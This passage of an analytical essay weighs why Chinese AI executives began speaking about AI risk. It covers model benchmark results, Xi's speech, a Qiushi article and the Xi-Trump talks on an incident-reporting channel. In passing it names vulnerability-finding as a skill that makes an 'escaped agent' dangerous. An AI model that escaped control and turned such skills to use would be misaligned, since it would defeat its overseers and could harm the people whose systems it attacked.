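Chinese models were also catching up. The commentator Zhou Li reported that Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is one specialised test, but finding weaknesses in software is one of the skills that make an escaped agent dangerous. Lu thinks this progress made the leadership take safety more seriously, while Xu says Chinese developers are still too far behind to feel the danger. Lu has the better case after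 the Kimi K3 incident, though Xu is right that American companies have more computing power and may be seeing things they have not published.

If Lu is right, better models could have led to both the official warnings and Tang's remarks, so the warnings need not have caused the remarks. Kimi K3 came out at the same time as the conference where Xi spoke, so the timing cannot show which explanation is right.

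The other complication is that executives could have taken the warnings as preparation for talks with Washington. Xi met President Trump in late September, when they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the November meeting adds little. Framework 3.0 appeared in English in September, and Qiushi's article came out three days before the November meeting. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, though, so diplomacy can't be the whole reason for printing that article.

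The most likely effect of Xi's speech was to make it safer for executives to answer questions about AI risk, because they could now repeat his words. Nothing in the symposium's text had offered as much protection. American warnings and the summer's incidents seem to have done more to start the discussion. By early December, the official warnings had not led any executive from the invited firms to make an unprompted public statement about catastrophe, but the strongest warning, in Qiushi, was then less than three weeks old.
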